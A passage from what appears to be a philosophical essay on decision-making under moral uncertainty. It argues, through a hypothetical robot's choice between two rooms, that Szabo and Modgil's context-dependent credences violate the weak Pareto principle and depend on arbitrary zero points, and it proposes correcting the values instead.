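FROBO goes to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible whenever the context can change the credences freely and some theory gives the worse option a higher value than another theory gives the better one. Here the two-level theory gives the right room a value of 3, while act utilitarianism gives the left room a value of 1.

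Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is a simplified version of admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, in which women did better than men in every department but worse overall, because women more often applied to departments that admitted few people. They conclude that the violation isn't really a problem, and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

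The comparison doesn't seem to justify the robot's choice. The women and men at Berkeley applied to different departments, so the overall rates correctly described what happened. But FROBO is one agent making one choice. If it used the first pair of credences for both rooms, the left room would win by 2.2 to 1.2. If it used the second pair for both, the left room would win by about 3.61 to 2.61. The right room wins only because the robot judges one room while mostly trusting act utilitarianism and the other while mostly trusting the two-level theory.

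The method also makes the choice depend on where each theory's zero is set. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's values doesn't change the theory's preferences, but the averages become 8.2 for the left room and about 3.9 for the right, so FROBO switches to the left room. Ordinary expected choiceworthiness, with one credence for each theory, doesn't have this problem.

Szabo and Modgil are still right that FROBO should trust a poor calculation less, but it can do this by correcting the values instead of the credences. Suppose FROBO thinks there is a 50% chance that the blockade will end soon, in which case saving the insulin achieves nothing. The left room's value then falls from 1 to 0.5 under act utilitarianism and from 4 to 2 under the two-level theory. With the original credences, the left room gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 and the right room gets 1.2. FROBO saves the patient, as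 Szabo and Modgil wanted, and no longer overrules a unanimous preference, because the right room now has the higher value under the two-level theory. Trustees who distrust the type 3 runs' predictions about the far future could likewise lower type 3's value for C and keep the same credence in type 3 for every grant.
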